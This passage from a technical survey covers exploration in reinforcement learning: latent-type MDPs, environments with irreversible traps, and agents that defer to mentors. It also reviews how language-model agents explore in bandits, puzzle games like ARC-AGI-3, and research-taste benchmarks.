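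Kwon and colleagues showed in 2021 that about H · (SA)^M episodes are enough, up to factors that depend only on M, if each type always responds the same way to the same action in the same state. When the remaining types would respond differently to an action, the outcome rules out at least one of them. This can happen at most M − 1 times in an episode, so the agent has to remember only those few observations instead of the whole history.

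Kwon, Mannor and colleagues (2024), in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable*, answered the question for all latent MDPs with a fixed number of types and H greater than 2M. Their algorithm needs about

(M⁴ · S⁶ · A⁴ · H⁷)^(2M−1) · M⁴ · H² / ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors and a term for the number of candidate models. This is exponential in the number of types but not in the length of the episode.

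The number 2M − 1 also appears in a simpler problem, where someone draws a coin from a bag with M kinds of coin and flips it 2M − 1 times. The results over many draws determine all the unknowns, which are M biases and M − 1 proportions. Kwon, Mannor and colleagues prove something similar for latent MDPs. The agent needs to learn how events at up to 2M − 1 moments of an episode occur together, and it can ignore combinations of more moments.

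Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find a policy for which two models that still fit the data make clearly different predictions. Policies that depend only on the state and the time are enough for this.
2. Collect data by switching between this policy and earlier ones at up to 2M − 1 moments, sometimes with a random action at the switch.
3. Discard the models that fit the new data much worse than the best one does.

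The algorithm stops when the remaining models agree closely about every such policy, then picks any one of them and returns its best policy. Until then, each round at least doubles some type's chance of getting from one state to another, compared with the earlier policies. A probability can't keep doubling, so the number of rounds is limited even though the agent can't see which type this is.

The guarantee is far from practical. For two types, ten states, five actions and episodes of ten steps, the first factor alone is 10⁵¹, compared with about ten million for the older rate, A^H, and 625/ε² for the lower bound. Even without its remaining factors, the new bound is smaller than A^H only when episodes last more than about 100 steps. Kwon, Mannor and colleagues left open how much the exponent can shrink, and whether some method can achieve regret of order √K with a factor exponential only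 in M.

### When the agent knows the models

If the agent knows all M models and the type stays the same in every episode, it only has to find out which model is true. Mutti and Tamar (2024) study this case in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*. They assume only that any two models differ by at least λ for some action in some state, and that the agent can reach each state within half an episode on average.

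The agent compares two candidate models at a time. It goes to the state where they differ most, repeatedly takes the action that distinguishes them, and eliminates the less likely one. Because it doesn't know which model is true, it tries the route to that state computed from each remaining candidate. Regret over K episodes is at most of order H · M² · log(MK) / λ⁴, and one factor of M is unavoidable. Without separation, regret grows at least as fast as √(MK) in the worst case.

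Mutti and Tamar show that more structure reduces the dependence on M, the number of possible models. With 100 models, the factor M² is 10,000. This factor falls to 200 if the models form ten groups of ten that the agent can tell apart, and to about 7 if each test rules out half of the remaining models.

When the type changes in every episode, an agent that knows the models has nothing to learn between episodes, but computing the best policy is still hard. Chadès and colleagues' PSPACE-completeness result for the finch problem applies here too. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) report that maximising reward for the worst type is also PSPACE-complete, and prove that it remains NP-hard when the policy can depend only on the state and the time.

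A small M makes approximate planning easier because the belief has only M entries. One standard method covers the possible beliefs with a grid, and its running time is exponential in M but proportional to H, S and A.

Chen and colleagues prove that planning remains NP-hard even with separation, and their planner takes time of order (SA)^(2·log(M/ε)/δ²). With 15 states, three actions, three types, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁴⁵.

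So how much a small number of types helps depends on where M appears in the learning bounds. Doubling M multiplies the bounds by between 1.4 and 6.3 if M is a factor, and roughly squares them if M is in the exponent. The table leaves out logarithmic factors, except where they are the main source of growth.

| Type | Models | Separated types | Cost of learning | How M enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
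| Fixed | Known | Yes | Regret of at most H · M² · log(MK) / λ⁴ | At most M², at least M |
| Fixed | Known | No | Regret of order √K in the worst case | At least √M |
| Fixed | Unknown | Not applicable | Regret of order √K, polynomial in S, A and H | Not at all, since there is one MDP |
| New each episode | Known | Yes or no | None between episodes, but planning is hard | In the exponent of the time for grid-based planning |
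| New each episode | Unknown, but type revealed afterwards | Not needed | Regret of at most H · S · √(M · A · H · K) | √M |
| New each episode | Unknown | Yes, with long enough episodes | M² · S⁴ · A² · H⁴ / ε² episodes | M² |
| New each episode | Unknown, with a weak hint | Not needed | Regret of order K^(2/3) | At most M^(8/3) |
| New each episode | Unknown | No | At least (SA/M)^M / ε² episodes in the worst case | In the exponent |

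## An environment with traps: when finding out which model is true cannot be undone

In the lock problem, the service lost one visitor when it chose a lesson badly, and it could start again with the next. An agent in a single long run may not get another chance. A trap is a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which reward is permanently lower. Only its belief kept the seller charging 1, and it could have changed the price at any time, so it was not in a trap.

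Suppose an agent stands in a hall with two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, the other to a room that gives 0 forever, and the agent cannot leave either room. In model L the left door leads to the room with reward 1, and in model R the right door does. The hall gives no reward and looks the same in both models.

The unknown parameter has only two values, and the agent learns which is correct with certainty after one step through either door. But if it opens the left door with probability q and the right one otherwise, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − q)·T under model L and q·T under model R. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Waiting in the hall adds 1 to the regret per step under both models. Therefore, no policy can achieve sublinear regret under both models.

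*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes this argument with two actions, one of which leads to a state where the reward is zero forever. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Gopalan and Mannor's theorem for the queue assumes that the start state recurs, which rules this problem out.

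The agent can do better only if it gets evidence without opening a door. Suppose a lamp lights up on one side of the hall at each step, and 60% of the time it lights up on the side of the good door. Each step then adds about 0.08 on average to the log-odds in favor of the good door. An agent with a million steps ahead of it can wait about 170 steps, until its risk of choosing wrongly is about one in a million. It loses 170 units of expected reward by waiting and about 1 through the remaining risk.

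### A safe income in the hall

If we remove the lamp and give the agent a reward of c for each step in the hall, staying there is worth c/(1 − γ). The left door is worth b/(1 − γ), where b is the agent's belief in model L. A Bayes-optimal agent opens the left door if b is above c, and the right door if 1 − b is above c. With c = 0.8, it stays in the hall at any belief between 20% and 80%. The hall reveals nothing about which model is true, so the agent stays there forever and, under either model, gets 0.2 less per step than it would behind the correct door.

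The discount factor cancels out of this comparison because a longer horizon raises the gain from the right door and the loss from the wrong one in the same proportion. For the print shop, a longer lease made testing the machine more attractive, because the shop could stop using a bad one.

If the agent could walk back out, it would open a door whatever its belief about which one is right. A wrong guess would delay it by one step and reveal the right door. With γ = 0.9, a right guess would be worth 10 and a wrong guess 9, compared with 8 for staying.

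### Judging an agent from where it stands

The agent in the bad room knows the true model and is acting as well as it now can, so a measure of learning arguably should not count it as a failure. Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, use an example like the two doors to argue that ordinary regret can fail to reflect learning. If the reward in the good room also rises with every step spent there, regret grows faster than linearly, even though the agent learned the parameter at once.

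They split regret at any given step into three parts:

- the reward the agent has already lost
- the future reward it will lose because it is in a worse state than an informed agent would be
- the future reward it will lose because it still acts worse than the best policy from its current state

Adelman and colleagues call the last part expected residual regret. With γ = 0.9, an agent that opened the wrong door one step ago has lost 1, will lose 9 more because of the state it is in, and has a residual regret of 0. They prove that, for finitely many candidate parameters and under further conditions, Thompson sampling's expected residual regret has an upper bound that shrinks exponentially.

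Residual regret shows whether the agent knows what to do next. But it is zero in both rooms, so it gives no reason to prefer one door to the other.

Asymptotic optimality applies the same idea to much larger classes of environments. Let h_t be the agent's history before step t, V* the best achievable value from there, and V^π the value of the agent's own policy. The values here are discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

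V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

Both values start from the agent's actual history, including its mistakes.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) allows any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The next observation and reward may depend on the whole history, so no state has to recur. The agent uses Thompson sampling, drawing a new environment from its posterior after each effective horizon, which is the number of steps that carry nearly all the discounted weight. With γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99% of it.

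The average gap between the two values provably goes to zero, but the theorem gives no rate, and the gap can widen again. As in the queue, the agent keeps drawing the true environment. In one example, the agent retests a useless path forever, though less and less often.

Regret grows more slowly than T if the environment is also recoverable. Recoverability compares an agent that follows any policy, however bad, for t − 1 steps and then switches to the optimal policy with an agent that was optimal from the start. As t grows, the difference between their expected values from step t onward must approach zero. The two-door environment is not recoverable because, after a bad policy, the first agent would have a value of 0 and the second a value of 1.

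Recoverability also depends on discounting. With a constant γ, the agent always looks about the same distance ahead, so an environment is recoverable only if recovery gets faster over time. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest discount schemes whose effective horizon grows slowly.

### When exploring isn't worth the cost

Leike and colleagues also compare Thompson sampling with Bayes-optimal behaviour in a bandit without traps. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 − ε. One of n other arms, each equally likely, gives a reward of 1, and the rest give 0. If ε is small enough, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls arm 1, so it loses ε per step compared with the best arm, or εn over n steps. Thompson sampling always draws a model in which some other arm is best, so it tries about n/2 arms before it finds the right one.

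With n = 1,000, ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99 and a new draw after every pull, the results are as follows.

| | Bayes-optimal | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Average regret after 1,000 steps | 1 | About 500 |
| Average regret after 1 million steps | 1,000 | About 500 |
| Share of the best possible discounted reward | 99.9% | About 10% |
| Loss per step in the long run | 0.001 | 0 |

Thompson sampling needs about 500,000 steps to catch up. Asymptotic optimality does not depend on losses before then, however large, while the discounted objective gives almost no weight to anything after the first thousand steps. The Bayes-optimal agent is not asymptotically optimal here, because the gap between its value and the best possible value stays at 0.001.

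The permanent loss can be much larger. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% probability to that date never coming.

At the start, the second action has a 25% chance of already giving a reward. With γ = 0.9, trying it once is worth about 0.59 on the scaled measure, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the agent becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, and the safe action provides no new evidence, so the agent never tries again. If the second action starts giving rewards at step 1,000, the agent misses half of the available reward from then on.

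Cohen and colleagues nevertheless consider it reasonable for a Bayes-optimal agent to stop exploring when exploration can be fatal.

### An agent that must try everything

An asymptotically optimal agent has to open a door eventually, because staying in the hall would lose 0.2 per step under both models. Without evidence, its choice can't depend on which model is true, so its chances of entering the bad room under L and under R add up to at least 1. Once it is in the bad room, it still meets the criterion for asymptotic optimality.

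Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result for agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment with computable probabilities. They also assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value can't approach the maximum.

Suppose the agent has tried some computable course of action n times in a recurring situation and never tries it again. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the next try, and then give the maximum reward forever. This environment is also computable, so the agent must be asymptotically optimal there too. But the agent gets the same data in both environments, so it never makes the next try in the second one either. Its value there stays below 1, the best possible value, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The agent must therefore try every such course of action infinitely often.

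If a course of action has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 tries and 0.005% after 10,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent will almost surely either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Losing that ability would severely restrict a capable agent in the real world. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he could never rule it out because he never tried it.

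The theorem covers two forms of asymptotic optimality, in which either the gap or its long-run average goes to zero with probability 1. Leike and colleagues proved a different form of convergence for Thompson sampling, but Cohen and colleagues report that Thompson sampling also tries everything.

The proof applies only if the imagined environment is in the agent's class, so a small set of possible parameter values helps when it excludes that environment. Suppose the hall has a third door that leads to a trap in both L and R. An agent that considers only these two models never has to open it, because it doesn't need to test anything on which all its models agree. The short list of models doesn't help with the other two doors, because L and R disagree about which one leads to the trap.

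### Letting an advisor act

Kosoy's agent can delegate a step to an advisor, who then chooses the action. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some ε. Kosoy calls such an advisor ε-sane.

Each of the agent's hypotheses combines a model of the environment with a policy for the advisor. The agent chooses actions by Thompson sampling, but it delegates to the advisor instead of acting if any hypothesis it still holds implies that the advisor would never take the chosen action. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, since otherwise a very unlikely one could make it delegate forever.

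In the hall with c = 0.8, suppose the advisor opens the good door with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise waits. The agent may draw model L, under which it should open the left door, but under model R the advisor would never open that door, so the agent delegates. On average, the advisor opens the good door on the tenth delegation. The agent loses 0.2 on each of the nine steps of waiting, so its expected regret is 1.8, however long the horizon.

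For N hypotheses and A actions, Kosoy proves that the agent loses at most this share of the maximum reward:

C · [ N⁶ · log N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1) · (1 − γ) ]^(1/4)

C is an unspecified constant, and τ reflects how much reward an ordinary, recoverable mistake loses. τ is large if the environment mixes slowly, meaning that the optimal policy takes a long time to settle into its long-run pattern. Doubling the number of hypotheses multiplies the bound by about 3, while halving ε raises it by at most 19%. If the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), becomes 10,000 times longer, the share lost falls to a tenth and the number of delegations grows about tenfold.

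The bound is informative only over very long horizons. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1, τ = 9 and C = 1, it drops below the maximum possible loss only when the horizon exceeds about 280 million steps. The theorem also assumes finitely many states, and the designer must set the algorithm's parameters for a particular discount factor.

Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is an agent called Mentee, which can handle environments in which no state recurs. It defers to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's.

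Mentee was tested in a ten-by-ten grid with reward dispensers and with traps that imposed a penalty of 30 on every later step. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor, Thompson sampling and two other exploring agents. But Mentee is safe only while it explores, because when it acts on its own it may generalise badly and walk into a trap.

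### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the agent cautious when it acts on its own as well. The agent adds models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β, then picks the policy with the best worst case among them. With β = 0.95, an agent in the hall opens a door only when it is more than 95% sure, compared with 80% for a Bayes-optimal agent.

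On its own, such an agent could stay in the hall forever, like the pessimist in Song and colleagues' example. Cohen and Hutter's agent therefore samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. Suppose the agent expects the mentor to open the good door, which is worth 1, while staying is worth 0.8. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers on about one step in ten.

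As with Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result. For any event in a chosen complexity class, the designers can set β high enough to make the probability that the agent is the first to cause it as small as they want, without having to define the event. However, the agent needs a posterior over a class that contains the true environment, and nobody can compute that posterior for realistic classes.

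### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the posterior with a measure of distance between situations. They assume that copying what the mentor did in another situation increases the risk of catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

They prove that, even with this assumption and a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is in general nearly certain to cause one in the worst case. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class simple enough to learn from examples. The agent can then bring both its rate of asking and its total extra risk down to zero as the horizon grows.

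In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this to earning reward in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. Their agent learns to predict the mentor's action, partly by asking at random steps. Before following a prediction, it looks for a nearby situation in which the mentor took that action. If it finds none, it asks for help.

Suppose one number describes each situation and the agent acts for a million steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 wrong predictions without asking the mentor. Each time, the mentor has already taken the same action in a situation within 0.001 of the current one, so each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe. The total risk is therefore at most about 3.2%. A catastrophe can lose at most a million steps of reward, so the expected regret is at most about 32,000.

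With n numbers per situation, regret and the number of requests both grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

For a million steps, this is about 3% of T if n = 1 and 53% if n = 10, so with n = 10 the agent would still need help on about half its steps. Regret here compares the agent's whole run with a separate run by the mentor, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps accumulating regret. The algorithm also requires the agent to measure distances perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues don't consider it ready for practical use.

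### Does an advisor assume the problem away?

These methods rely on outside knowledge of where the traps are. Some such knowledge is unavoidable, because without it every agent fails in the two-door example. Kosoy uses an advisor because people often have this knowledge but can't write it down as a formal model.

An ε-sane advisor doesn't need to know everything and may take the best action only once in a hundred steps. In a bandit without traps, an advisor who picks arms at random can qualify, and an agent that always delegated would keep losing a fixed amount of reward per step relative to the best arm. The agent therefore still has to learn which safe actions give the most reward. The 2024 result shows that even an agent with a perfect mentor has to learn when to ask.

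The objection is stronger for avoiding the traps themselves. If the advisor opens the wrong door 5% of the time, an agent that relies on the advisor has an expected regret of 0.05 per step. That is better than losing 0.2 in the hall, but total regret still grows linearly. Kosoy rules this out by requiring an advisor who never enters a trap. Cohen and Hutter, and Plaut and colleagues, allow worse mentors, but their guarantees are then relative to the mentor, so an agent can meet them and still have the same accidents as its mentor.

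An advisor may also avoid dangers without knowing about them. Cohen and colleagues point out that some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated that a mentor would never perform them, but the mentor might not recognise the danger if the agent started one. In such cases, letting the mentor choose the actions is safer than relying on the mentor to veto the agent's.

When no mentor is available, near misses could provide some of the missing evidence. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after surviving serious food poisoning. Their current model doesn't cover this kind of learning, which would work only for dangers that have milder versions.

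## Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments: do they explore to find the rules?

A language model can act in an environment if software describes each state in words and carries out the action the model outputs. Like the memory-based agents trained on sampled tasks, it can learn during a run without changing its weights, because the text it reads includes the record of earlier steps. But its pretraining rewards accurate text prediction, which does not obviously encourage it to choose informative actions.

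### Early tests with five-armed bandits

In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether language models explore without help. They put the rules of a multi-armed bandit and the results so far into the prompt, then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to pick the next arm. In one version with five arms, the best arm gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%.

The only set-up that led to satisfactory exploration asked GPT-4 to reason step by step and gave it a ready-made summary of each arm's results. In most of the other set-ups, the model settled on one arm too early.

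An agent that tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the highest observed success rate can easily abandon the best arm. The best arm fails on its only trial with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four succeeds with probability 0.87. If both happen, the best arm's observed rate stays at zero while the other arm's stays above zero, so the agent has at least about a 35% chance of never trying the best arm again.

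Running language models is expensive, so researchers often have only a few short runs, in which total reward depends heavily on luck. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore also counted suffix failures. A run has a suffix failure at step t if the agent never picks the best arm from step t to the end. They also tracked how often the agent picked its least-used arm, to detect the opposite fault, in which the agent never narrows down its choice.

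These results come from models that are now several generations old. The results also show only what the models did unaided, and a programmer doesn't have to leave exploration to the model.

### Thompson sampling in words

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, distinguish between a language model that is expected to work out a learning algorithm by itself and a known algorithm whose steps language models carry out. They built an agent of the second kind, using Thompson sampling. The belief is a text that describes what the agent knows and how uncertain it is about the rest. In each episode, ordinary code calls three language models in a fixed order:

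1. The first reads the belief and writes down one hypothesis about the environment.
2. The second picks the actions that would be best if the hypothesis were true.
3. The third reads the record of the episode and rewrites the belief.

None of the prompts asks for exploration. The agent explores because the hypotheses vary, as in the queue.

One of their tasks is a lock with a code of three different digits, which allows 720 codes. After each digit, the agent learns whether the digit is in the right place, belongs elsewhere in the code or isn't in it at all. Suppose the code is 483 and the agent first tries 427. The feedback leaves 42 possible codes. If it tries 438 next, it learns that 3 and 8 have to swap places, and it can open the lock in the third episode.

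Arumugam and Griffiths compared this agent with three earlier designs. Reflexion has a language model write advice to itself after every episode. In-context reinforcement learning puts past episodes into the prompt, sometimes leaving some out at random. In-context policy iteration uses language models to simulate the results of each action, then picks the action with the highest predicted reward. All the agents used GPT-4o unless noted otherwise.

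| Task | Runs of the new agent | Result for the new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Five-armed bandit, 100 steps | 20 per setting | Lower regret than exact Thompson sampling at the best setting |
| Customer service, 20 turns | 20 | Far better than the earlier designs if its first belief included the true fault |
| Three-digit lock, 8 episodes | 20 | Lower regret than the earlier designs |
| Wordle, a five-letter word game, 6 episodes | 40 | Lower regret than the earlier designs |
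| RiverSwim with three states | 40 | Nearly linear regret with GPT-4o, on a par with exact Thompson sampling with o1-mini |

The bandit result depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how much a language model's output varies. At a temperature of 1 or below, the hypotheses often favoured the arm with the most successes so far, so the agent tended to exploit too early. At 1.2, the hypotheses varied more, and the agent did better than exact Thompson sampling. Arumugam and Griffiths warn against broad conclusions from 20 runs and expect the agent's regret at the lower temperatures would have grown linearly over a longer period.

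In the customer-service task, the agent had to find out why a product wasn't working. GPT-4o wrote the first list of possible faults and sometimes left out the true one, so the agent had the same problem as the duck managers, whose candidate models were all wrong. Even so, the earlier designs did not do significantly better than the new agent. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the true fault was on the list, the new agent did far better than the others, but it had a hint that they lacked.

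In the lock and Wordle tasks, in-context policy iteration never earned a reward, so it had nothing to learn from and acted at random. Reflexion at first advised trying untested digits or letters but gave no plan for doing so. Every design did better with DeepSeek-R1 than with the weaker GPT-4o. But the best earlier design with DeepSeek-R1 was not significantly better than the new agent with GPT-4o, so on these tasks a fixed exploration procedure helped about as much as a stronger model.

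### A river that needs persistence

RiverSwim, which Song and colleagues also used, is harder because the same action can have different results. In the three-state version, an attempt to swim upstream succeeds 35% of the time. The large reward is 1, while the small reward is 0.005 and adds up to at most 0.03 over a six-step episode. An agent that always swims upstream, even after failed attempts, reaches the far end within five steps about 55% of the time.

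Agents using Reflexion gave up after failed attempts and settled for the small reward. Agents using in-context reinforcement learning found the best policy in just over a quarter of runs and settled for the small reward in 60%.

With GPT-4o, the new agent's regret was nearly linear too. Because the agent writes out its belief, hypotheses and actions, Arumugam and Griffiths could see which step failed. Many hypotheses were close to the truth, but the model that chose the actions misread probabilities or didn't look far enough ahead. More probing wouldn't fix this planning failure. The model that updated the belief also occasionally dropped a transition, and the agent stopped learning if it needed that transition to reach the large reward. Telling the agent the results of swimming downstream in advance helped in many runs, but too many others still failed.

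With o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, regret grew more slowly than linearly and was about equal to that of exact Thompson sampling. The GPT-4o runs that Arumugam and Griffiths analyse in detail also used lower temperatures, so the model may not be the only cause of the difference. Switching from GPT-4o to o1-mini hardly affected Reflexion and made in-context reinforcement learning worse.

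When Arumugam and Griffiths added a fourth state and lengthened the episodes to 20 steps, the agent's regret with o1-mini was linear again. This was partly because the agent was slow to rule out transitions that never happen. With their prior, exact Bayesian updating gives an outcome about 97% probability after it occurs ten times out of ten, but the language models kept too much probability on the alternatives and made up rewards for them. The agent also chose bad actions even when its hypothesis was accurate.

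### When the best experiment is never the best action

Thompson sampling only takes actions that are best under some hypothesis, even when a language model carries it out well. When the lock code was 483, the agent entered 4 again in the second episode although it already knew that digit was correct. It could have tested a new digit there instead, but then it could not have opened the lock in that episode.

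Arumugam and Griffiths use an 11-armed bandit to show how much reward Thompson sampling can lose by never pulling an arm just to learn from it. One of the arms numbered 1 to 10 always gives a reward of 1, and the other nine give nothing. Arm 0 gives 1/(2k), where k is the number of the winning arm, so a single pull identifies the winner. Thompson sampling never pulls arm 0 because its reward is never more than 0.5. If arms 1 to 10 are equally likely to win, exact Thompson sampling loses 4.5 in reward on average before it finds the right one, while an agent that pulls arm 0 first loses about 0.85.

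They therefore also built a version of information-directed sampling, the method that Diaz used for the queue. Language models estimate each action's expected loss and information gain, and ordinary code chooses the action. In ten runs, this agent found the strategy of pulling arm 0 first. It also beat their Thompson sampling agent on the lock. However, the prompt included a reminder that a poor action can be informative, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have taken this into account without it.

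### Games without instructions

Newer tests don't tell the agent the rules or the goal. The best known is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, 55 for the organisers' tests and 55 for a competition.

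*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) separates exploration, which means learning the rules and goals, from execution, which means carrying out a plan. The score counts both kinds of action together. If a good human player needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

(h / a)²

up to a limit of 115%. If h is 20, an agent that spends five extra actions on testing the controls scores 64%, and one that spends 20 extra scores 25%. Unlike regret, the score compares the agent with a person who also had to discover the rules, so an agent can score 100% and still lose a lot compared with a player who knew them from the start.

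*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 3, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so that figure may have changed.

The newest scores, dated December 4, 2026, come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. A provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories.

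| Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With enough memory, the best models now discover the rules of these games and use them about as efficiently as good human players. The large gaps between the columns show that a low score can come from forgetting, since an agent that loses the result of a test has to repeat it or guess. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When it could keep its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

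Scores also depend on which games the agent plays. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but the 30% comes from a separate ARC Prize test and the 100% from the public games. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) argues that the public games can't measure exploration, because simple strategies work in all 25 of them. In eight, repeating a single action 50 to 200 times is enough. Finishing such a game is weak evidence that the agent looked for the rules, although the squared penalty keeps the score low if a person needs far fewer actions.

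### Separating discovery from planning

A high score on unseen games shows that an agent's exploration, inference and planning were good enough in combination. It doesn't show how much the agent tested its environment, since an agent that guesses the rules correctly from the first screen needs few tests. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state. This is evidence of good inference, but it doesn't show how the agent chose its tests.

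*DiG-bench* (2026) separates some of these abilities by having models play with and without the rules. If a model wins only when it has the rules, its problem is discovery. If it loses even with the rules, at least part of the problem is planning or execution. One of the games remained unbeaten even when models had the rules. The comparison doesn't show whether a model that fails to discover the rules ran too few tests or misread their results. To find out, researchers have to examine the tests and the conclusions separately, as Arumugam and Griffiths did for the river.

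An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 has to make sense of the grid before it can work out the rules, and some failures happen at this first step. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes results on the benchmark to perception rather than planning. *DiG-bench* rewrote five public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, and humans no longer had their usual advantage of needing fewer actions. The text versions couldn't reproduce every spatial puzzle exactly, so they may also have been easier in other ways.

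### Choosing experiments

A research agent has to choose experiments and also write the code to run them, so a poor result may only reflect bad programming. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two jobs. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, runs it and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next. It has up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 GPU and 120 hours of elapsed time.

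The eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, usually with six runs per task, and recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. The experts had the same budgets and coding agent as the models, but no AI help designing or interpreting experiments. The best expert attempt on each task was the human baseline.

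Claude Opus 5.5 was the most efficient model, at 2.3 times the baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it needs about 17 hours of computing to match a result that takes the expert 40. Claude Fable 5.1 was at about 1.7 times the baseline, but its interval of 0.76 to 3.81 includes 1, so it is unclear whether it beat the experts.

The efficiency of the leading models, meaning how quickly they reach a good result, has grown faster since December 2025, doubling about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

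Jaffe and Sherburn's design removes differences in coding ability, but it doesn't measure choosing an experiment separately from interpreting the result. A model could also do well by starting from methods that usually work, without choosing experiments for the information they give. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the tasks' quick feedback and clear scores may make the models look better than they would in other research.

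*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgement without letting them run experiments. Models chose between two AI safety research proposals and were scored on how often they agreed with experienced researchers. Over 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Unlike the models in TasteVal, which could correct a bad first idea after seeing its result, these models had to judge proposals before anyone had tried them. Agreement with researchers is also a different measure of success from the one in TasteVal, since the proposal researchers liked less might turn out to be the more informative one.

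TasteVal doesn't measure whether a model gives up the right amount of reward for information. It scores only the final submission, so a failed experiment uses computing time but doesn't directly lower the score. In the bandit and the river, by contrast, every test takes away from the reward the agent is trying to maximise.
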